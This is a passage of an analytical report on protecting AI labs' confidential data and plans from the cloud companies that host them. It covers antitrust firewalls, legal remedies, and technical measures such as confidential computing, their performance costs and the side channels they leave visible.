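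These documents don't prove the public claim false. They may come from a different company, and two teams can negotiate separately while an executive above them decides that the deals make sense together. The claim also covers only who made the decisions, so it could be true even if the company let both negotiating teams and its AI developers read the lab's forecasts.

Some information did reach people responsible for the whole company. Notes from one cloud company's board meeting record that the company had received early access to hardware innovations through its partnership.

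### What two merger firewalls required

Regulators have published detailed firewall terms in merger cases where a company bought a supplier or competitor of its own customers. In 2017 Broadcom bought Brocade, which competed with Cisco in fibre channel switches (devices that connect servers to storage). Broadcom also designed chips for Cisco's switches and needed Cisco's confidential plans to make them, much as Amazon needs to know what Anthropic wants from a future Trainium chip. The FTC's *Decision and Order* allowed the purchase but required a firewall around Cisco's information.

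Google's position after buying ITA in 2011 was closer to that of a cloud company hosting an AI lab. ITA's software, QPX, searched for air fares for travel websites, including the five largest comparison sites, and Google was planning its own flight search service. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2011) warned that Google could use information from its contracts with these sites to compete with them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2011) sets out the terms of Google's firewall.

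| | Broadcom and Brocade | Google and ITA |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Designing, making and selling the chips for Cisco | Serving the customer, billing, forecasting capacity, and improving ITA's products as ITA had before |
| Separation | A separate building if available, a locked room for Cisco's hardware and a separate IT system | Most flight-search staff may not open customers' software settings or product plans |
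| Staff who change teams | May not work on competing chips or switches for 12 months | May move at once but may not use what they read |
| Senior executives | The head of the chip division and some corporate officers may keep supervising other Broadcom chips | The ban on opening files covers only people who develop or direct flight search day to day |
| Who checks | An outside monitor for five years, paid by Broadcom | The Department of Justice, which can demand records, interviews and an audit at Google's expense |
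| End date | August 2027 | October 2016 |

Both firewalls are weakest for senior executives. Broadcom's executives still had to obey the limits on using Cisco's information, and Google's had to obey similar limits, but executives, like a supplier's directors, can't forget a customer's plans. Recusal doesn't work well because somebody has to decide how to divide money and chips between the labs and the company's own models. Executives could receive one combined forecast for all customers, but a few labs may account for most of it, so it could still reveal their plans.

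The 12-month ban on changing teams would protect some kinds of lab information better than others. A launch date or a weekly revenue figure would be worth little after a year, but an engineer who had learned what a lab wanted from its 2028 chips would still know something useful. A longer ban would be hard on the supplier, since few people can build very large AI clusters and its own AI division wants those people too.

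Under the Google judgment, an employee had not "used" a customer's information merely by having seen it before. Employees could rely on "unaided memory" as long as they hadn't memorised the information on purpose and weren't trying to evade the judgment. That rule is realistic for most office work, but it would leave a large gap for AI research. The engineer in an earlier example who remembers nine failed training settings could skip all nine in a new job without opening a document. To prevent this, a supplier would have to keep the engineer from working on its own models.

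Google could also use customers' bug reports and search records to improve its fare-search software, including versions it didn't sell. It couldn't extract an identifiable customer's settings from those reports or records. A similar exception would let a cloud company use a lab's fault reports to improve the network it trains its own models on.

The FTC order gave Cisco better protection from indirect use of its information, because it covered notes and analyses based even partly on that information. A lab would want the same wording, so that a sales chart drawn from its billing records would be as confidential as the records. But the order didn't cover general components that Broadcom used across its chips. This gap would matter more to a lab than it did to Cisco, because a cloud company may train its own models on the chip the lab helped improve.

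### How well the firewalls were checked

Broadcom's monitor could interview staff, inspect premises and read almost any relevant record. The monitor had to report to the FTC within 30 days, then every six months for two years and once a year after that. The monitor's five-year term began when the purchase was completed, so unless the FTC extended it, the order will have no monitor for its last several years.

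When the order became final, the FTC said the firewall "effectively addresses the potential for competitive harm". The FTC was predicting how Broadcom would behave, not reporting that the firewall had worked.

Google had 30 days to send the Department of Justice a compliance plan, which the department could reject. It also had to run a website for complaints and forward them to the department twice a year. Travel sites could use the website to report unfair treatment, but they would rarely have known about a leak.

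The American Antitrust Institute (2011), which campaigns for stronger competition law, objected that the judgment left Google's long-term incentives unchanged. The Department of Justice thought that five years would give customers time to find another supplier. One customer, the comparison site Kayak, had moved to ITA's competitor Amadeus for most of its international fares by 2014, according to Skift (2014). Skift attributes the change partly to Amadeus's improved product, so it is weak evidence of whether Google kept its customers' secrets.

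Northrop Grumman's purchase of Orbital ATK in 2018 led to a more serious dispute. Northrop made missiles, and Orbital was the largest supplier of the solid rocket motors that Northrop and its competitors needed. The FTC (2018) required Northrop to sell motors to competitors on equal terms and to put a firewall between the motor business and the rest of the company. The Department of Defense's *Notice To Publicize Consent Order, Notify Public of DoD Compliance Officer* (2024) explains that the firewall covers information from both rival missile makers and rival motor suppliers. The order lasts until June 2038. The department appoints the compliance officer and, as the missiles' main buyer, has its own reasons to want competition.

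In July 2019 Boeing withdrew from a competition to build a new nuclear missile, partly because of what one of its executives called Northrop's "unfair advantage" in rocket motors. That October the FTC demanded information about Northrop's compliance in a missile competition, probably the same one (Censer 2019, *Northrop says it has received 'civil investigative demand' from Federal Trade Commission*). Northrop won the contract in 2020 as the only bidder, and the FTC's investigation was still open in January 2023, according to the Marine Corps Times (2023).

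Neither Boeing's complaint nor the investigation shows that Northrop broke the firewall, since its advantage could have come from price or supply. The delay still matters for AI labs, because a lab releases several models a year and an investigation lasting more than three years would probably end too late to help it.

### A court that trusted the company's incentives

UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, agreed to buy Change Healthcare, whose network carries claims between doctors and many insurers. The Department of Justice sued to block the purchase, arguing that UnitedHealth could use rival insurers' claims data to copy their plans. UnitedHealth promised to sell a competing claims product and adopt a "firewall policy". Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, has cited the case as an example of a company offering its own remedy.

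The judge ruled for UnitedHealth in September 2022. He reasoned that to misuse the data, the company would have to break its firewalls and contracts and risk the large business its services division, Optum, did with other insurers. None of the rival insurers' witnesses said their companies would innovate less after the purchase. The government dropped its appeal in 2023.

The judge accepted that the business a supplier would lose, M in the earlier formula, was large enough to deter misuse. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could make the same argument. But UnitedHealth had to defend its claims against government lawyers, with witnesses and internal documents, and no court has tested an AI supplier's firewall this way.

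It is not publicly known whether UnitedHealth's firewall has held. A 2024 ransomware attack on Change exposed the records of about 190 million people, but the attackers were outsiders, so the breach isn't evidence about the firewall.

### Regulators' changing view

Competition authorities distinguish structural remedies, such as selling a business, from behavioural ones, such as a firewall. By 2020, structural remedies were "strongly preferred" in the Department of Justice's manual, even when a company was buying its own supplier, as quoted in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2023). Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in August 2021 that Northrop's was the only one of the agency's five defence merger orders since 2000 to rely entirely on behavioural remedies. Defense One (2021) quotes her as "skeptical that behavioral remedies alone are sufficient", especially for large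 firms with substantial market power. Warren's office (2021) reported that Khan agreed such remedies had often failed.

The agencies have since become more willing to settle cases, but not much more willing to accept firewalls. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes their current leaders as preferring sales of businesses and being uncomfortable with behavioural remedies. White & Case's *Merger enforcement by the numbers* (2026) lists 11 structural remedies, one behavioural and one mixed from January 2025 to March 2026. There are exceptions. The FTC accepted some behavioural commitments when Boeing bought the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Signals New Era in Antitrust Enforcement*.

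Courts may be more willing to accept them. In a case about the mattress maker Tempur Sealy, a judge accepted supply agreements, showroom space reserved for competitors, and the sale of some stores, according to McDermott's *US antitrust M&A activity*.

For an AI supplier, a structural remedy could mean selling its data centres or its own AI business, which would be far more drastic than a firewall. Regulators usually impose either remedy when they review a merger, but the companies in the early AI partnerships didn't have to report their deals to US merger authorities. Weber and Levesque explain why in *Cloud service-AI partnerships*. Microsoft hadn't gained control of OpenAI as the reporting rules define it, and OpenAI was a non-profit. Amazon and Google had lent Anthropic money that would later convert into shares, and companies don't have to report such loans until they convert.

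The FTC also seems unlikely to demand firewalls based on its own staff's study. Ferguson and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing it but objected to the section on possible harms, which included suppliers' access to sensitive information. Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) quotes Ferguson's advice to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

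### What labs can do for themselves

A lab can divide its work among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. But more companies then hold some of its information. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. A lab that moves from one supplier to four raises the chance of at least one leak that year from 5% to 18.5%.

Whether the lab benefits depends on how much each supplier's part reveals. In the table, the lab loses 100 if everything leaks, and the losses from partial leaks are invented for illustration.

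| Information | Loss if one of four suppliers leaks its part | Expected yearly loss with one supplier | Expected yearly loss with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing used | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Sales to each customer | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Launch date of a new model | 100 | 5 | 18.5 |

Dividing work among several clouds hides a lab's total usage well, but it makes a launch date harder to keep secret because every cloud that will sell the model on the first day has to know the date. A lab could reduce this risk by launching on one platform first, but parity clauses may forbid that.

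Contracts and technology can also make it hard to add a supplier. FTC staff found that several partnerships restricted the lab's ability to work with other cloud companies. Moving also takes time. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. A lab may have to rewrite software for a different chip and pay fees to move its data. Anthropic has already done much of the rewriting, since its software can run on four families of chips.

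A lab can more cheaply withhold details from its supplier. It can keep its experiments out of support requests and order capacity without saying which model it is for. This works only until the supplier needs the details to do its job. For example, if a lab won't say where its users are, the supplier may put the lab's chips in the wrong region.

A lab that ran its own data centres would keep its telemetry from competing cloud companies, though chip makers, landlords and lenders would still learn part of its plans. Switching is also slow. Anthropic's cloud contracts run for years, so it will need contractual protection for as long as they last.

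### What the law can repair after a leak

A lab with evidence of a leak could sue for breach of contract. It would have to prove that the supplier broke a particular clause, which is easier if the clause lists the permitted uses of the lab's information. Lost profits would probably be most of the lab's loss, but standard cloud contracts often exclude compensation for them, so the lab would need to negotiate that exclusion before signing.

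US trade secret law gives labs more protection, because a court can order a company to stop using a secret and award the owner's loss or the company's gain, plus up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the secret, so firewalls and limited-use clauses also help a lab win its case. A training method would usually qualify as a trade secret. Billing records are less certain to qualify, because the supplier created them and the contract may let the supplier use them. Federal law limits court orders that would stop people from taking a new job merely because of what they know.

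Under US antitrust law, an injured company can recover three times its loss, as the Department of Justice notes in its statement on Google and ITA. In the earlier example, the lab lost 60, so the supplier would owe 180. If discovery always led to a successful claim, the chance of discovery needed to deter copying would fall from 32% to about 11%, ignoring the part of the payment that would return to the supplier through its shares in the lab. But the lab would have to show harm to competition as well as to itself, which is much harder than proving that an employee opened a file.

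Courts and regulators can sometimes make a company delete what it built with leaked information, as well as pay money. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. A similar order could force a supplier to delete a model trained with a lab's secret method, though its engineers would still remember the method.

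## Technical limits on what the operator can see

A firewall works only if a supplier's employees follow its rules. Encryption can keep a lab's code, data and model unreadable even to an employee who breaks those rules. But it can't conceal how many chips the lab uses or when they are busy, because the supplier owns the building, powers the machines and sends the bill.

How much protection a lab needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. A curious employee of the cloud company might look at whatever the ordinary tools show. A determined operator might alter the software or open up a server. An outside intruder, such as another customer of the same cloud, would have to break in.

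### Encryption and who holds the keys

Cloud companies routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, so someone who stole a disk or tapped a cable could not read the data. Protecting a model while it runs is harder because the chips have to compute with its actual weights. Methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which presents a design for running models securely on another company's machines. The weights must therefore be unencrypted at some point on hardware the supplier owns.

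The lab also has to decide where to keep the key that decrypts the weights. The most convenient place is the cloud company's own key management service, which releases keys according to rules the customer sets. These rules stop a curious employee, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the cloud company could bypass them, since it runs the service. A lab can avoid this risk by running its own key server elsewhere, though building a secure one is difficult. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from the research organisation RAND to create the key inside protected hardware and never let it leave.

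### Servers that staff can't log in to

Amazon protects customers' data mainly by denying its own staff access to it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that nobody can log in to the host machines in its Nitro system or read the memory of a customer's server. Staff maintain the machines through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reports that the design also covers servers with Trainium and Nvidia chips. The design slows some repairs, because when staff can't diagnose a rare fault on the original machine, they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

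The security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's claims about Nitro in 2023 and affirmed them, and Amazon has written the access limits into its service terms (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). Amazon has since produced a mathematical proof, about 330,000 lines long, that part of Nitro's software keeps customers' virtual machines separate. The proof covers starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announced the verified software for servers with Graviton5, a general-purpose processor rather than an AI chip.

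Nitro protects well against a curious employee, but the customer still has to trust Amazon itself. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that Amazon writes the control software and can update it while customers' machines are running. Annapurna Labs, the unit that builds Nitro's hardware, also designs Trainium. If Amazon used an update to read a lab's data, it would break its own service terms and risk losing many other customers, but the lab couldn't prevent it.

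### Following a model through a protected machine

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer even from a determined operator. The server's main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, and the AI chips encrypt what they send and receive. Before releasing any secrets, the lab asks for attestation, a signed report of the software and security settings on the machine. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each Nvidia chip signs with a private key that Nvidia builds in at the factory. An operator therefore can't forge the report just by changing the software.

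The table follows a model through such a machine, assuming that the lab runs its own key server and uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It combines the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the description of the hardware by Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*

| Step | What happens | Where plaintext exists | Who could reach it |
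|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The lab encrypts the weights and stores them in the cloud | The lab's own machines | The lab |
| Start-up | The server starts a protected virtual machine, and its chips sign their reports | Nowhere on the server | Nobody |
| Key release | The lab's key server checks the reports and sends the key in a form only this machine can open | The key, in protected memory | Software inside the virtual machine |
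| Loading | The processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the AI chips, which decrypt them again | Inside the processor, and in the AI chips and their memory | Software inside the virtual machine, or someone who defeats the hardware |
| Running | Users' requests go in and answers come out | As above, plus any server that decrypts requests on the way | As above, plus the cloud company if it runs that server |
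| Deletion | The virtual machine shuts down, and the lab withdraws its access to the key | Nowhere, if the hardware clears its memory | Anyone who kept the encrypted file and later obtained the key |

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. If the cloud company wrote the program, the lab needs to read the source code and confirm that the running version matches it. This is a particular problem on model-hosting platforms, where the host may supply much of the software. The host may also decrypt customers' requests before passing them to the protected machine, which would let it read the requests but not the model's weights.

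### The cost in speed

In mid-2026, three groups published measurements of how much confidential computing slows recent Nvidia chips. All three work for companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns, though two also reported some very large ones. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the most detailed tests.

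| Source | Chips | Cost when serving users | Cost when training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less output | Not measured |
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | About 1–3% less output if well configured, 30–40% if not | Steps take 10–13% longer, or 24% in one test with 8-bit numbers |
| Verma and Drean | Up to eight B300s or H200s | Each token takes from 1% to over 100% longer | 18–32% less output |

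Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic on the chips. The delays come from crossing the encrypted links between chips. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each command from the main processor to an AI chip took about 12 microseconds longer. One program sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added more than 2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands avoids most of this delay. The 34–39% loss in another test occurred because, in confidential mode, the serving software had to stop and copy each new token back from the AI chip before preparing the next step, which left the chip idle. Moving the copying to a separate part of the program removed nearly all of that loss.

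Training loses more because the chips constantly exchange results. Verma and Drean adapted existing models. Their worst results came from a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, which made the fixed delays a larger share of each step. When they updated every parameter, they lost 18% and 21%. These two figures are more relevant to a lab's main training run, which also updates every parameter.

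The training run in the earlier example used 100,000 chips for 90 days. A delay of 10–13% would extend it to 99–102 days, and a 21% loss of output would extend it to 114 days. At $5 per chip-hour, about what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May 2026, the extra time would cost between $110 million and $290 million.

The real overhead could be much higher, because these tests ran on single machines with at most eight AI chips, and the run would need 12,500 such machines. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode stops AI chips from sending data straight to the network, so the data has to go through the main processors over a much slower encrypted path. They didn't measure the effect on training across many machines, where the chips exchange data at every step.

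### Which chips offer protection

| Chips | Protection | Reach | Who vouches for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper | Confidential computing, but with unencrypted links between AI chips | Up to 8 chips | Nvidia and the maker of the main processor |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200 and B300) | Confidential computing with encrypted links | Up to 8 chips | Nvidia and the maker of the main processor |
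| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Confidential computing with encrypted links | A rack of 72 chips | Nvidia, which also makes the main processor |
| Google TPU, from the Trillium generation | A "hardened" platform with no operator login | Described for Google's own private AI service | Google |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro's ban on operator login, plus attestation of the software | Individual servers | Amazon |

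Vera Rubin was in production by June 2026. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft, CoreWeave and SpaceX's AI business among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. Our example run would still need about 1,400 racks. Nvidia presented a way of protecting several machines together at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), which suggests the limit on size may be temporary.

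Protection is harder to verify on TPUs and Trainium, which matter a great deal to Anthropic. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls the TPU platform's security "comparable to" ordinary confidential computing. But Google checks the machines against its own internal records, and the paper describes a service for users of Google's products, not TPUs that a lab rents. Amazon extended attestation to servers with AI chips in 2025, according to a talk summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS* records an earlier Amazon plan to encrypt data all the way to its Trainium2 chips, but this doesn't show that labs now have that protection.

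When a cloud company runs Nvidia's chips, it can't fake an attestation report unless it compromises the hardware or gets Nvidia's help. Google and Amazon run AI chips they make themselves, so a report signed by either company gives less assurance to a lab that distrusts it. Nvidia isn't neutral either, since it invests in labs and builds models. If a lab uses Nvidia's service to check the reports, Nvidia could also learn how many chips the lab has started and when.

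Apple has a stronger arrangement for the part of its private AI service that it began running on Google's cloud in 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies". It controls the software, keeps a permanent record of every machine in the service and, for the most sensitive components, requires signatures based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also built open-source software for the host machines. A customer with enough bargaining power can therefore get strict technical limits from a company it competes with. But Apple's system answers users' requests, so it doesn't show that the same protection would be practical for a large training run.

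### What encryption leaves visible

Even with perfect encryption, the supplier can count a lab's machines and measure the electricity and network traffic it provides to them. Confidential mode disables some of the chips' detailed performance tools, which would leave an operator with less telemetry, but it barely changes their power draw. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a chip averaged 577 watts without confidential mode and 545 with it. An operator could therefore still look for the regular power cycle that distinguishes training from other work.

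Encryption doesn't normally change the size of a file. If a lab stores an encrypted model that takes up one terabyte, the operator can guess that it has about 1 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 500 billion at two bytes. The computing bill alone wouldn't reveal the number of parameters.

A lab can hide the size of a model file by padding it with meaningless data. Doubling a one-terabyte file costs very little, although the operator may still be able to estimate the model's size roughly from the number of chips that run each copy. The lab can also pad every answer to the same length before sending it to users, since text takes up little space. This hides the length of the answers but not the number of requests. Padding the traffic between chips during training would be much more expensive, because slow links already delay the chips.

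### Hiding a training run behind dummy work

Disguising the power swings of a training run is fairly cheap. Suppose the 100,000 chips in the example use 140 megawatts at full power, but spend a fifth of their time at half power while they exchange results. Running pointless calculations during those pauses would use another 14 megawatts on average. Over 90 days, at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $1.8 million, though the added calculations might also slow the real ones. The power meter would then show a steady load, but the operator could still recognise training from the network traffic.

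Hiding the dates of the run costs far more. The lab could keep the chips for 180 days, train for 90 of them and spend the other 90 on dummy work with the same power use and traffic, so that the operator couldn't tell which half was real. At $5 per chip-hour, the dummy half would cost $1.08 billion, as much as the real one. These figures are illustrative, but the cost of hiding the dates is likely to stay high because chips running dummy work can't do anything useful.

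Dummy work also can't help a lab that wants to look smaller, because it raises the operator's estimate of the largest run the lab could have done. A lab short of chips would do better to mix training with experiments and users' requests on the same machines. That makes the signals harder to interpret without wasting chips, although the operator still knows how many chips there are.

### Bare-metal rental

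*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports that leading labs rent bare-metal servers, install their own software on them, and generally limit the operator to read-only access. A curious employee of the operator can therefore see much less.

A determined operator can still get in through the small management computer in every server, which can restart the server or change its basic software, or through the network cards, some of which contain a complete computer of their own. Nvidia's network cards can keep altered software even after someone wipes the server, so a lab has to check the cards before it starts work, and the cloud company has to clean them before the next customer arrives. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* now advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to companies that build leading models. It would combine a lab's control of the machine with encryption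 that hides the lab's data from the operator.

### Physical attacks and outside intruders

Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware. In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks on the protected memory of Intel and AMD processors that required attaching equipment inside the server. Some of the attacks recovered keys for signing attestation reports, which an attacker could use to make an unprotected machine look protected. Flaws also keep appearing in the chips' own software. Google Cloud's release notes list one affecting Intel's system in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's in April.

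An outside intruder would struggle to carry out a physical attack in a guarded data centre, but the supplier's own staff work there. The supplier would still have to plan the attack, and it could face a lawsuit or criminal charges if anyone found out. Physical attacks are therefore a less likely route for commercial spying than forecasts and billing records, which staff can read without tampering with equipment.

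Outside intruders are more likely to exploit a cloud company's mistakes. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates AI clouds, tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. Most of the providers were neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. In their report on the tests, Nanos and colleagues describe clusters where they could see information about other customers, and one where they could run their own code on another customer's machines. They demonstrated that attack only between two accounts they controlled.

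One provider had given the testers a monitoring dashboard whose access key let them read every customer's records, including how busy the chips were, how much data passed between them, project names and the number of requests to customers' models. The tests exposed information about customers including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. A competing lab renting from the same cloud could have seen telemetry normally available only to the operator.

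The providers have since fixed the faults or confirmed in writing that they have. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 25 had broken isolation, so we can't calculate a failure rate. They also looked mostly at clusters offered to ordinary customers, and a leading lab would usually have stronger separation. The risk is probably greatest for small labs that rent a few shared machines.
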